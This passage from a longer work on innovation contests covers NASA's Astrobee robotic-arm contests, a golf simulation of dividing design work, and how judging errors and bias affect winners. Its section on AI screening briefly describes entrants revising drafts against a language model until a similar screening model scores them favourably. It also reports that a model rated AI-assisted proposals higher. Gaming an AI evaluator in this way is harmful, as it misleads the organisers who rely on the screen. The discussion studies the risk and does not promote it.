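Some of this saving is lost to dividing the work, explaining it to each new person and combining the results. Cascade, a workflow for sorting large collections into categories, used workers who spent as little as 20 seconds each. It reached 80–90% of the quality of experts' work but needed six times as much human labour. Its cost was still competitive with that of experts, and because many people could work at once, it could finish in as little as five minutes.

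## NASA's robotic arm contests: one problem divided in five ways

Before several of the contests described so far, such as Merck's, Harvard's and the PLINK team's, specialists had to decide which part of a problem to give to outsiders. In 2018 and 2019, researchers working with NASA studied how much this decision matters. They divided the design of one small robotic arm in several ways and held 17 contests on the whole arm and its parts.

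### Why contests need problems that stand alone

Someone who designs a part must know what the rest of the system requires of it. An engineer inside the organisation can ask the colleague designing the next part, but a contest entrant has little information beyond the problem statement. The seeker therefore has to define the interfaces in advance, meaning what the parts pass to one another and how they fit together.

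Several accounts of outside innovation include this condition. Terwiesch and Xu's model of contests excludes complex problems with ill-defined interfaces. Lakhani, Lifshitz-Assaf and Tushman (2013), in *Open innovation and organizational boundaries*, link where innovation happens to how tasks can be divided and how knowledge is distributed. Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf (2022), in *Towards a solver-aware systems architecting framework*, report a common view that crowds are unlikely to solve whole complex problems, because the parts depend on one another and on knowledge of their context.

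On this view, dividing the problem comes first, and a contest is one way to get a part solved. *MIT INSPIRE*, an early poster by Szajnfarber, Lifshitz-Assaf and Vrolijk from the project behind the arm contests, describes the change as one from picking a "prizeable" problem to picking the prizeable parts of any problem.

A seeker who accepts this still has to decide where to divide the problem. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) complained that much research had examined the benefits of modular designs, but little had examined how people choose the modules or the risks of choosing them badly.

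### Seventeen contests for one arm

Astrobee is a free-flying robot that works inside the International Space Station. It can unfold a small arm to grip a handrail, which saves power and gives its camera a steady view. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center designed the arm that went to the station. The arm pans and tilts, and its simple clamping claw comes loose easily in an emergency.

The arm suited an experiment because it combines mechanics, electronics and software, so the researchers could divide it either by function or by engineering discipline. NASA also already had a solution to compare with the entries. *Linking solver characteristics, solving processes and solution attributes* (Szajnfarber, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting Astrobee Challenge Series. A team from George Washington University ran it with NASA on Freelancer.com, a website where people find paid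 work and organisations hold contests.

The team first rewrote NASA's requirements for people outside the space industry. It spelled out rules that specialists take for granted, such as limits on debris and materials that give off gas. It simplified the shape of the connection to Astrobee so entrants wouldn't need expensive design software. It also specified the space in which the arm had to work, because the real arm relies on Astrobee to move it roughly into position.

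These changes made NASA's actual arm an unfair comparison, since it was designed for a slightly different problem. So Anthony Hennig, one of the researchers, wrote a reference design that used the Ames team's principles and materials but met the contest's exact specification. He then adapted this design to most of the contests for parts of the arm.

The contests covered five versions of the problem:

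- The first version was the whole arm.
- The second cut it at the wrist, into an arm and a hand.
- The third cut it below the shoulder, which left a simpler arm and gave more of the work to the other part.
- The fourth divided it by discipline, into mechanical, electronic and software problems.
- The fifth picked out eight small problems that outsiders might be well placed to solve. One was to stop the gripping surface from slipping, which a materials scientist might know how to do.

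Entrants submitted documents rather than hardware. In most contests, the winner was the design that met all the requirements and did best on a single measure, usually low mass. To set the prizes, two experts in space robotics estimated how long a professional would need to solve each problem. The team multiplied these times by a typical American wage and scaled the results to fit the site's normal range of $250 to $5,000. The prizes totaled $26,000.

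The table lists the entries to each contest. In a "fully detailed" design, the entrant had chosen or sized every component and defined how the components fitted together.

| Version | Contest | Prize | Entries | Judged | Fully detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole arm | $5,000 | 27 | 18 | 11 |
| Cut at the wrist | Arm without hand | $4,000 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| | Hand | $1,500 | 16 | 14 | 5 |
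| Cut below the shoulder | Shoulder | $1,500 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| | Everything below it | $4,000 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| By discipline | Electro-mechanical arm | $4,000 | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| | Power and data electronics | $1,500 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| | Software architecture | $1,500 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| | Positioning software | $500 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Small problems | Attachment mechanism | $500 | 21 | 19 | 13 |
| | Mechanical clamp | $250 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
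| | Electric clamp | $250 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| | Unfolding joint | $250 | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| | Gripping surface | $500 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| | Health-monitoring software | $250 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| | Electronics box | $250 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| | Analysis of the box | $250 | 8 | 7 | 3 |

(The judged column adds up to 214, although Szajnfarber and colleagues give the total as 211.)

### How outsiders coped with the whole arm

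The team tracked 16,249 potential solvers. Of these, 6,219 began work, which seems to mean that they downloaded the detailed documents for at least one contest. Fewer than one in 40 of those who began, 147 people, submitted a total of 263 entries, and more than 70% of these solvers submitted only one.

The whole-arm contest attracted more entries than any other, although it was expected to be the hardest problem for a crowd. The team rated 11 of its 18 judged designs (61%) as fully detailed, and the other seven as detailed in at least one respect. The fully detailed share was 37% (17 of 46 judged designs) in the four contests that asked for one side of a cut arm, and 70% (80 of 115) in the eight contests on small problems.

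Designing half the arm therefore seems to have been no easier for entrants than designing all of it. Perhaps fitting an unfamiliar interface was as hard as designing the other half. The whole-arm contest also offered the largest prize and lasted 82 days, longer than any other. The prize is unlikely to be the full explanation, because two of the half-arm contests offered $4,000 and only 9 of their 23 judged designs were fully detailed. But 18 designs are too few to rule out luck.

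A more basic weakness of the comparison is that people chose which contests to enter. If stronger engineers preferred the whole arm, it would have received better designs even if it was harder. The researchers allowed this because they wanted to see which problems people would choose. To measure the effect of the division alone, they would have had to assign solvers to contests at random, as the Harvard team did with its rules on sharing code. The contests also ran in six waves over a year, and some people reused earlier designs, although the researchers found no general decline in participation.

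A complete design can also be a poor one, for example if the arm is too heavy. But in its feedback on Freelancer's page for the whole-arm *NASA Contest*, NASA called the winning design "very innovative" and the lightest and most feasible of 48 entries. The same page lists 32 entries and the researchers' dataset has 27, perhaps because incomplete or repeated uploads were counted differently.

A seeker who divides the arm needs a good design for every part. In principle, the three detailed arms and five detailed hands from the wrist version could make 15 combinations, more than the 11 detailed whole arms. The discipline version could make 144 (12 × 1 × 4 × 3), but all of them would use the same electronics, because only one entrant submitted a fully detailed design for that part. If that design didn't work, NASA would have had no complete arm from those four contests. The dataset contains each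 contest's entries but no assembled arms, so it can't show how many combinations would fit together.

Division also increased the work of judging. The team spent about a day on each solution, and sometimes much longer. At that rate, one expert would have needed most of a working year to judge the same entries, and that time would probably cost far more than the prizes. Half of all the entries came from the eight contests on small problems, which offered only $2,500 in total.

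### Who the solvers were

The whole-arm result is less surprising given who took part. "Who Is in the Crowd?", an earlier paper on the same contests, found that many contributors had training in the relevant disciplines and could provide high-quality engineering analysis, according to a summary by George Washington University's *Complex Systems Design and Operation*. Like the winners of the Netflix Prize, these contributors had expertise in the field but came from outside the organisation running the contest.

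The university's summary suggests that if many entries are competent, a seeker can use a contest to explore the range of possible designs quickly and cheaply, as well as to find a winner. But entrants who didn't win kept the rights to their designs unless they sold them, so NASA could learn from a losing design more easily than it could build one.

These contests could also provide better evidence on expertise distance than the InnoCentive studies did. Everyone who registered had to rate how far space robotics was from their own field on a similar seven-point scale. They answered before entering any contest, so winning couldn't influence their answers, and the researchers also have answers from people who never submitted anything. The public dataset can't be used to test whether distant solvers won more often. The team left out the link between winners and their survey answers to protect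 the winners' privacy, because Freelancer publishes their profiles. Other researchers can still study whether distance affects who enters and who completes a design.

Two later presentations looked at how novel the designs were. Dharmarajan (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Guidelines for Solver-Aware System Architecting (SASA)*, compared how each entry performed a function, such as grasping, with how NASA's design did it. Entries that used a different physical principle counted as more novel than those that differed only in details. In a poster with the same title, Szajnfarber, Panchal and colleagues (2022) report that solvers' approaches to grasping differed between versions of the problem, which suggests that how a seeker frames a problem influences the ideas it receives.

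It is unclear whether a broad or a narrow problem produces more novelty. Dharmarajan gave arguments for each. A broad problem allows more possibilities, but people may fall back on traditional methods when a task is very complex. A narrow problem allows fewer, but solvers can concentrate on it. Dharmarajan hypothesized a "bathtub" curve, with the most novelty for the broadest and narrowest problems, but the results were inconclusive. The presentation also did not establish how novelty relates to quality.

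### The extra work of dividing

To separate the hand from the arm, the researchers had to design a new plate to join them, with connectors for power and data, and decide which requirements each side had to meet. The whole-arm contest needed none of this. Mukherjee, Hennig and colleagues (2021) used the arm contests to study this extra work in *When Decomposition Increases Complexity*, and found that separating parts completely, so that people can design them in parallel, can make the overall problem substantially more complex. The added complexity came from creating interfaces and allocating functions to the parts.

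An interface can also exclude good designs. Szajnfarber and colleagues give the example of an arm and a hand that share a power supply. The simplest rule gives each a fixed amount of power. This could rule out a hand that grips with an electromagnet, even if it would be worth designing a low-power arm to go with that hand or having the two use power at different times. The seeker could instead let entrants use as much power as they liked, then look for pairs that stayed within the total. With the three arms and five hands from the wrist version, the seeker would have 15 pairs to check.

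Some parts can't be given their own contest until others have been decided. According to Freelancer's page for the software architecture *NASA Contest*, entrants will receive the location, range of motion and control modes of every motor in the arm, and details of the data the sensors can provide. Someone had to choose those motors and sensors before anyone could enter. The organiser of a single contest can leave the design to the solvers, but an organiser who holds a separate contest for each part has to make many design decisions first.

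Vrolijk (2022), a dissertation on how organisations formulate problems for outsiders, found that solvers may reformulate a problem to apply their own expertise, and that this produces useful solutions. It also found that seekers shape problems around the solutions they already know and what they think solvers can do. A seeker who specifies every interface tightly may leave solvers little room to reformulate the problem.

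### Golf as a model of design

No one could afford to repeat the arm contests with every combination of people and parts. Szajnfarber, Topcu and Lifshitz-Assaf ran a computer simulation instead, using golf as a stand-in for design. On each hole, a player drives the ball from the tee, plays one or more approach shots along the fairway, and putts on the green. Every stroke starts from where the previous one finished, much as one design decision limits the next. The simulated course has nine identical, straight holes of 700 yards, and three kinds of player:

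- A professional plays every type of stroke well and consistently, and earns a wage for each stroke.
- Amateurs are worse on average and vary more. A hundred of them compete, the seeker uses only the best result, and it pays one prize.
- Driving specialists hit longer drives than professionals but otherwise play like amateurs. The seeker takes the best of three and pays a higher wage than a professional's.

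The seeker can assign a golf hole as a single task or divide it after the drive, before the putting, or at both points. After each part, the next player continues from the ball closest to the cup. Each part can go to any of three kinds of player, which makes 48 possible arrangements. The researchers simulated each one 1,000 times and recorded the strokes taken, the cost, and the share of strokes played by professionals, since an organisation may have few experts to spare.

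The researchers set the players' abilities so that a single professional beats even the best of 10,000 amateurs on the undivided hole. Any later advantage for amateurs therefore comes from dividing the work, not from a contest so large that someone plays a brilliant round by chance.

Dividing the hole helps amateurs because nobody has to be lucky several times in a row. Suppose that an amateur plays an outstanding stroke once in 20 attempts. Among 100 amateurs, the chance that at least one will play three in a row is

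1 − (1 − 0.05³)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.2%

But if everyone plays one stroke, the seeker picks the best ball, and everyone continues from there, the chance of getting an outstanding stroke at all three stages is

(1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)³ ≈ 98%

Dividing the work also has drawbacks. A professional can aim the drive at a favourite spot on the fairway for the approach, but only when playing both shots. The rule for choosing a ball also ignores how many strokes each ball has taken. A ball that is one yard closer to the hole wins even if it took two more strokes to get there, and with 100 amateurs this happens often.

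The best division therefore depends on who plays. If professionals play every part, the seeker should keep the hole undivided or separate only the putting. If amateurs play every part, the seeker should separate only the drive. Specialists do best with all three parts separate, though by a small margin.

### What the best arrangements have in common

Mixing types of player gives the best results. When a specialist drives and amateurs play the rest of the hole, performance is 29% better than with a professional alone, at lower cost and with no professional time. Two other arrangements also perform better, cost less and use less professional time than a professional alone. In both, a specialist drives, amateurs play the fairway, and either amateurs or a professional putt.

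Most ways of dividing the work were much less successful. Only 27% of arrangements improved performance, and 51% were worse than the lone professional "on all measures". ("All measures" must mean performance and cost, because no arrangement can rely on professionals more than having one do everything.) A seeker who divided the hole and assigned players without much thought would probably have done better to hire one expert.

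Szajnfarber and colleagues draw two rules of thumb from these results. One is to isolate a part that matches an outside speciality. Replacing a professional with a specialist for the drive, with everything else unchanged, improved performance by about 29% on average and by at least 20% in every case. (A footnote gives the average as 36%.) The change also reduced the cost by 8% on average, although some arrangements became more expensive.

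The other heuristic is to hold a contest for the part of a problem where results are very uncertain but little skill is needed, which in golf is putting. Replacing a professional with amateurs on the green improved performance by only about 2–5% and made no clear difference to cost, but it reduced the share of strokes that professionals played by about 19% on average. The benefit also depended on the earlier shots, because amateurs did better when the ball was already close to the hole, while professionals were much better from the edge of the green.

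When the researchers halved the specialists' advantage in distance over professionals, or doubled the cost of coordination, only the arrangement with a specialist and amateurs still beat the lone professional on every measure. A better rule for choosing balls, which considered strokes as well as distance, had the same effect, because keeping track of every ball cost more than it saved.

In one test, the researchers changed the distribution of the amateurs' approach shots so that most were much shorter, with a typical value of 80 instead of 200. No arrangement then beat the professional on all three measures, though three were better on at least one measure and within 20% on the others. The researchers consider this case probably unrealistic for golf, but in a real design problem the seeker usually can't tell in advance whether good attempts will be this rare.

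### From golf to robots

The simulation shows that a good division can turn a problem only experts can solve into one that others can help solve. The model probably overstates how often this happens in engineering. As the researchers acknowledge, almost every attempt at a hole eventually gets the ball in, whereas many attempts at a design produce nothing that works. One golfer passes only the ball's position to the next, but an arm and a hand must be compatible in size, weight, power, data and timing. The seeker in the model can also find the closest ball without error, while the NASA team needed about a day to assess one entry.

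Contests may also be much smaller than the model assumes. The arm contests received about 15 entries each on average. With 15 amateurs instead of 100, the chance of an outstanding stroke at all three stages falls from 98% to about 15%. The chance that one of the 15 would play all three outstanding strokes is only 0.2%, so dividing the work helps small contests too. But the arm contests produced only one detailed electronics design, which suggests that a seeker running small contests cannot count on a good result for every part.

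Szajnfarber and colleagues argue that the heuristics still apply to a robotic arm. The equivalent of the drive might be the friction of the gripping surface, since a materials scientist could work on it without knowing much about robots. The equivalent of putting might be the gripper, because a novice can design a simple clamp and it is hard to know in advance which kind will work best.

The entries to the arm contests fit the heuristics fairly well. For the gripping surface, 14 of the 15 judged designs were fully detailed, the highest share in any contest. So were 36 of the 48 designs for the attachment mechanism and the two clamps, but only 5 of the 14 for the complete hand, even though the hand contest offered at least three times as much money. These figures support the heuristics only weakly, because a smaller design is easier to finish. A proper test would compare how well the finished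 parts worked.

### Looking for problems to open

A seeker could also look for suitable parts before deciding how to divide a system. Szajnfarber and Vrolijk (2018), in *A facilitated expert‐based approach to architecting "openable" complex systems*, call a subproblem "openable" if outsiders are likely to be able to contribute to it, given how crowds solve problems. In their method, experts who know the system meet in a workshop, where a facilitator helps them find openable subproblems. The seeker then accepts only divisions that include some of these subproblems. The paper demonstrates the method on NASA's Asteroid Grand Challenge, a programme to find asteroids that threaten people and work out what to do about them.

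This reverses the usual order, in which engineers divide a system for technical reasons and then ask whether outsiders could do any of the parts. It could reveal opportunities that the usual division hides. It could also rule out the best technical division, so it is worthwhile only if the outsiders contribute enough to compensate. Szajnfarber and Vrolijk don't recommend it for every system. They offer it partly to organisations under political pressure to make better use of the crowd. Such organisations might otherwise choose the wrong problems for their contests.

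The method still depends on experts predicting what outsiders can do, and the whole-arm contest suggests that these predictions can be too pessimistic. Later work has tried to rely less on them. Gadi, Szajnfarber and Panchal (2025), in *Extracting Design Process Heuristics*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by trial and error, to learn how to divide a simulated robotic arm and assign the parts. They found that the best rules depended on the problem's complexity, the solvers' abilities and the designer's priorities, so a seeker would need some idea of who is likely to enter before deciding what to ask them.

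## Choosing the winner when the entries are hard to judge

A contest saves the seeker from solving the problem, but someone still has to recognise the best entry. If the evaluator can't tell good entries from bad ones, the winner from a hundred entries is no better than one picked at random.

### Strong and weak evaluators

Evaluators differ in how often they are wrong and how easily an entrant can mislead them. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are roughly these:

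1. A formal check applies exact rules to the whole answer. A program can check every step of a mathematical proof this way. The main remaining risk is that the seeker has stated the wrong problem.
2. A physical test measures how something performs, as the Board of Longitude did with Harrison's watch. It covers only the conditions of the test.
3. A hidden test set measures a program's predictions on withheld cases. It is cheap to use, but leaked answers and leaderboard overfitting can spoil it.
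4. An expert panel reads a proposal and predicts whether it will work, as InnoCentive's seekers did with paper solutions.
5. A popular vote counts the preferences of people who may know little about the problem. When Britain's Natural Environment Research Council let the public name a polar research ship, "Boaty McBoatface" won the online poll, as Dahlander and Piezunka (2020) recall in *Strategies for Leveraging Crowds*.

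The order isn't strict. A good panel can be more reliable than a hidden test with unrepresentative cases, and a vote is a sensible way to find out what people like. But a seeker often can't choose the method. For example, a seeker can't test a proposal for five years of research until the research is done.

### How judging errors reduce the benefit of more entries

Suppose the quality of entries is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge gives each entry a score equal to its quality plus a random error, also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of s. If s is 1, the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the entries.

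Let M be the expected quality of the best of n entries, which is 1.54 for ten entries and 2.51 for a hundred. Scores vary more than quality does, with a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the winning score is on average M × √(1 + s²). But on average only a fraction 1/(1 + s²) of a high score comes from quality, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives

expected quality of the chosen entry = M / √(1 + s²)

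| Entries | Perfect judge (s = 0) | s = 1 | s = 1.73 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 1.03 |

A seeker with ten entries and a perfect judge does better than one with a thousand entries and a judge whose s is 3. The winning score can also badly mislead an overseer, because with a hundred entries and s = 3 it averages 7.9, ten times the winner's true quality.

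By this formula, extra entries never lower the winner's expected quality as long as s stays the same. But a judge who reads more entries has less time for each. If s rises from 1 to 3 when the number of entries goes from 10 to 100, the winner's expected quality falls from 1.09 to 0.79.

Real judges seem to make errors of about this size. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) examined 138 business plans from a startup competition, each scored by three to five investors. Agreement between individual investors was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the investors' shared opinion is a fair measure of quality, s is about 1.73, and a single judge's choice has half the advantage of the true best entry. The real error is probably larger, because investors can also share a mistaken opinion.

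### How judges treat unfamiliar ideas

Random errors at least give every good entry the same chance, but judges may also consistently favour some kinds of idea. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running part of a medical school's grant competition as an experiment.

Researchers submitted 150 short proposals for work on endocrine (hormone-related) disease, and the best 12 won $2,500 each. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished medical researchers from inside and outside the field as judges, and gave each a random set of 15 proposals. The judges scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was judging. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in the 2,130 scores, which again suggests an s of about 1.7.

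Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each judge was to each proposal by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the judge's publications. Judges gave lower scores to work near their own field. The closest judges scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant judges did, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 for all scores. The organisers had assigned proposals at random, so this is good evidence that expertise made judges harsher, perhaps because specialists notice more faults.

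A ranking based only on the closest experts differed from the ranking based on all the judges by an average of 32 places. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50. Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts' ranking was more meaningful, especially among the best proposals, but they had no measure of true quality to check this against.

They also measured each proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjustment for factors such as the author's publications and the proposal's length. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, while a little novelty helped. This evidence is weaker than that on expertise, because nobody could assign novelty at random and the estimate uses only 689 scores, equivalent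 to about 50 proposals. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel research is less promising on average.

Judges could therefore overrate an entry from a distant field because they don't know enough to see its faults, or underrate it because it combines ideas in an unfamiliar way. Either error makes the best entry less likely to win.

Piezunka and Dahlander (2015), in *Distant search, narrow attention*, studied how organisations respond when they receive many suggestions. Their data came from a company that sells software for collecting ideas from the public, and covered 105,127 suggestions to 922 organisations. They analysed the text of the suggestions to estimate how unfamiliar each one was to the organisation that received it. Organisations were less likely to choose unfamiliar suggestions, and according to Greve (2015), in *Online Suggestion Boxes*, this tendency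 grew stronger as the number of suggestions increased.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game* compares this to returning from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easiest messages first. Staff who are expected to act on a fixed share of suggestions have a particular reason to pick the easy ones. However, records of what organisations chose can't show whether the suggestions they ignored were any good, and most of the suggestions were everyday ideas rather than solutions to a defined problem.

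A bias like this can cancel the benefit of reaching distant solvers. Suppose that 10 of 100 entries come from distant fields and are on average as good as the rest. An unbiased judge would choose one of them 10% of the time. If the judge marks them down by one standard deviation of the scores, about the gap between the least and most novel grant proposals, one of them will win less than 1% of the time. The seeker will still have to pay someone to read them. At InnoCentive, judges may sometimes have been biased in favor of distant solvers.

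### NASA's solar storm forecasts

People who ask for an outside solution may not use it, even when a test has shown that it works. For *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA*, Lifshitz-Assaf (2018) followed 98 scientists and engineers at the agency's Space Life Science Directorate for three years and conducted 104 interviews.

In 2009 the directorate published 14 of its most important research problems on InnoCentive, TopCoder and a similar site called Yet2.com, while its own staff continued to work on them. More than 3,000 people from 80 countries took part and sent in over 300 solutions. NASA's researchers judged three of the problems solved and six partly solved. The internal work produced no major advance on any of them in the same period.

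The most impressive result was in forecasting solar particle events, or solar storms, which can endanger astronauts and damage satellites. The best existing programs could predict a storm only one or two hours ahead, with 50% accuracy. NASA offered $30,000 for a program that could predict one between four and 24 hours ahead. More than 500 people expressed interest and 11 submitted solutions. The winner, a semi-retired radio engineer in rural New Hampshire, used radio equipment on the ground instead of the usual satellite data. He reported 75% accuracy eight hours ahead, and NASA's specialists got 80–85% when they tested his method.

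Managers expected this success to lead to more contests. But at a workshop to plan them, some researchers refused to offer any of their important problems. One scientist said that people came to NASA to do something nobody had done before, and called open innovation "quite a slap in the face".

Over the next two years, 43% of the people Lifshitz-Assaf studied opened their work to outsiders. For example, a NASA laboratory tested a flexible graphite material that a European solver had submitted for packaging food. Another 33% protected their work from outsiders, and the rest had little to do with the contests. Most of the protectors (22% of the whole group) appeared to cooperate, but offered only minor problems and never tested the solutions they received. One lead scientist said he couldn't remember where he had put one of the solutions. The other protectors (11% of the whole group) openly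 refused. One of them, who had only six or seven solutions to evaluate, compared looking for good ideas from outsiders to searching for a needle in a haystack.

Lifshitz-Assaf attributes the split to how people saw their profession. Those who resisted thought of themselves as problem solvers, and a contest gave the best part of their job to someone else. Those who adopted outside solutions came to call themselves "solution seekers", whose job was to find an answer wherever it came from. Age, training, seniority and even success in finding solutions through the contests did not explain who adopted outside solutions, but people who had moved between projects and disciplines were more receptive.

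This explanation is plausible, but it's hard to tell cause from effect. People might have started calling themselves solution seekers only after they decided to use outside solutions. If experience in several fields does make people more open, managers could encourage such experience. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Twenty Years of Open Innovation* recommends moving staff between departments for six to twelve months.

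Engineers can have good reasons to reject an outside solution, such as the cost of maintaining it, which mattered to Netflix. But the people who never tested the solutions they received couldn't have known whether they had such reasons.

### Blind review, more judges and shortlists

Blind review prevents judges from favouring people they know or institutions they admire. It would also have helped at NASA if researchers had compared inside and outside solutions without knowing which was which. But judges can still mark down unfamiliar ideas. The medical school's judges didn't know who had written the proposals and still gave the most novel ones lower scores.

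Using several judges reduces random error. If k judges make independent errors, averaging their scores divides s by √k, so nine judges with s = 3 are as good as one with s = 1. A seeker must then choose between more entries and more careful judging. If s is 3 and the judges have time for 1,000 readings in total, the expected quality of the winner is:

- 1.03 with 1,000 entries that one judge reads,
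- 1.82 with 100 entries that ten judges read,
- 1.47 with 10 entries that 100 judges read.

Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove a bias they share. It can even make the bias more damaging, because it reduces the random differences between scores that sometimes let an unusual entry win. Adding judges who know less about the subject may not help much either, since they can miss faults that a specialist would see.

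A seeker can instead try to match each entry with suitable judges. Xi, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Matchmaker?*, tested a program that did this for a Harvard startup competition with more than $500,000 in awards. Judges rated the quality of 309 matches between judges and startups, and they rated the program's choices about as highly as those of human experts. However, if specialists are harsher, an entry with well-matched judges may lose to one whose judges know less. Organisers can reduce this problem by adjusting scores for each judge's strictness and closeness to the subject.

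A physical test is a better remedy where one is possible. A seeker can't usually ask a hundred people to build prototypes, but it can ask the few on a shortlist. Suppose a judge with s = 3 picks the ten most promising of 100 proposals, and a test then identifies the best of the ten without error. The expected quality of the winner is about 2.0, compared with 0.79 if the judge picks the winner alone and 1.54 if the seeker tests ten randomly chosen proposals. A poor judge is much more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing a winner, because the best entry only has to be in the judge's top ten.

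This works only if the finalists are willing to build something and the test measures what the seeker needs. A biased judge can also leave every unusual entry off the shortlist. The seeker could reserve a few places for such entries, using a measure of novelty like the one from the grant experiment. Boudreau and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers such a measure alongside the scores.

Dahlander and Piezunka recommend attracting fewer entries. They argue that a seeker who wants original ideas should invite people selectively and add a few hurdles to deter the less committed, so that unusual entries get more attention. This makes sense for a company with thousands of suggestions, but much less for contests like InnoCentive's, which received ten submissions on average. Hurdles could also deter outsiders who aren't sure their knowledge is relevant.

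### Screening entries with AI

AI can read thousands of entries cheaply, so organisers have started to use it for the first round. *Can AI Help in Crowdsourcing?* (Bell, Pescher and colleagues) took an earlier approach, using simpler statistics to analyse 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. The best previously published models based on theories of creativity couldn't pick out the ideas that experts liked most, but a simple model could remove many that experts considered bad. In a later article, *Smarter Idea Selection*, Bell explains that managers can decide how many good ideas they are willing to lose in exchange for a shorter list.

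"Good" and "bad" here mean what the experts judged to be good and bad, so a screen of this kind will reproduce any bias they have. According to INFORMS's *New Study Taps Artificial Intelligence to Streamline the Crowdsourcing of Ideas*, one of the model's predictors removes "atypical" ideas. Removing them may be efficient when most are poor, but it's a serious risk for a seeker looking for something unusual.

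Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment on people who screen entries with help from a language model. It used 48 real entries to a 2024 contest on health equity at MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners included 72 experts, such as MIT Solve's staff and reviewers, and 156 students. They had about two and a half minutes to pass or fail each entry. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order:

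- without AI,
- with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry,
- with GPT-4's recommendation and its written reasons.

People passed 68% of entries when they worked alone, 62% when they saw a recommendation and 57% when they also saw reasons. GPT-4 itself would have passed 42%, because the researchers had set its threshold to reject more than half.

The written reasons mattered most when GPT-4 rejected an entry on subjective grounds. Without GPT-4's help, people passed 76% of these entries. A recommendation without reasons lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and one with reasons lowered it by 32. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds, adding reasons made no clear difference. GPT-4 generally swayed experts about as much as it swayed students.

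Lane and colleagues point out that the reasons a language model gives are plausible text, not a reliable account of how it reached its recommendation. The experiment measured whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they chose better entries, so the extra rejections may have been an improvement or a mistake. Today's models are much better than GPT-4, but this could make people more willing to accept their errors.

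MIT Solve later used AI to screen real applications. The system passed some, failed others and sent uncertain cases to staff. In an audit described in MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, people agreed with 70 of 80 decisions. In eight of the ten disagreements, the AI had passed an entry that people would have failed, which is the safer mistake because a later round can still reject the entry.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* also found that AI could support funding decisions comparable to human reviewers' at a tenth of the cost. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* found more agreement between AI and investors (0.51) than between individual investors (0.25), although the difference was significant only at the 10% level. But agreement with human judges is a limited test of AI when the judges may be biased against the ideas the seeker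 most wants.

Spain's innovation agency tested how well evaluators could predict the social impact of startups that had applied for grants in 2025. It ran the test after the real decisions so that it wouldn't affect who got money. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, AI-generated scores and explanations made evaluators' predictions slightly but consistently better, though all groups found the task very difficult.

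### Entries written for the judge

Park, Piezunka and Dahlander (2024) argue that people who submit ideas to an organisation look at its earlier choices to work out what it wants. Those whose ideas don't fit tend to stop submitting. The remaining ideas may be more relevant, but they become more alike. ESMT Berlin's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* adds that newcomers, who know less about past choices, made the ideas more varied again. A judge's bias against unusual entries can therefore reduce their chance of winning the current contest and the number submitted to later ones.

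AI makes it easier to produce an entry that looks good. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) presents a model in which competition pushes people to spend too much effort on routine work that raises their score, and recommends tasks where creative work matters most. An entrant can also use a language model to assess drafts and keep revising until the assessment is favourable. If the organiser screens entries with a similar model, the entrant has in effect tailored the entry to the screening process.

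*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared how GPT-4.1 and a human panel scored 36 research proposals that people had developed with AI and 34 that they had developed with other people. GPT-4.1 gave an average score of at least 4 to 42% of the proposals developed with AI and 24% of the others. The panel gave such scores to 17% and 18%, respectively. With so few proposals, the gap in GPT-4.1's scores could be due to chance, but an organiser should check for a similar difference before letting a model reject entries on its own.

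### Dividing the judging into parts

If an entry is too complicated to judge as a whole, a seeker can divide the judging instead of the problem. NASA's arm contests partly did this by checking the requirements separately from the mass. *InnoEval* (2026) describes an AI system that scores research ideas separately for clarity, novelty, feasibility, validity and significance.

Dividing the judging helps most when a more accurate evaluator is available for some of the parts. Suppose quality is the sum of four equally important and independent parts, and a judge's overall error of s = 3 comes equally from all four. If the seeker can measure two of the parts exactly, s falls to about 2.1, and the expected quality of the winner among 100 entries rises from 0.79 to 1.07. If the seeker also gives the judge's scores for the other two parts a tenth of the weight of the measured ones, the winner's expected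 quality rises to 1.86.

However, this calculation assumes that entrants don't change their behaviour. Once they know the weights, they have good reason to work on the parts the seeker measures and neglect the other two, much as the Netflix teams pursued accuracy over simplicity.

Separate verdicts can also be less reliable than an overall one. In MIT Solve's audit, people thought at least one of the AI's stated reasons was wrong for 53% of the entries that both they and the AI had rejected. A seeker who used those reasons to tell applicants what to fix would often have misled them, even though the decision to reject was right.

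Somebody also has to judge how the parts fit together. A business plan may describe a good product and a large market but have no realistic way to get the product to its customers. Five specialists who each score one criterion could all give the plan high marks.

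## AI models: many attempts at the whole or many small steps

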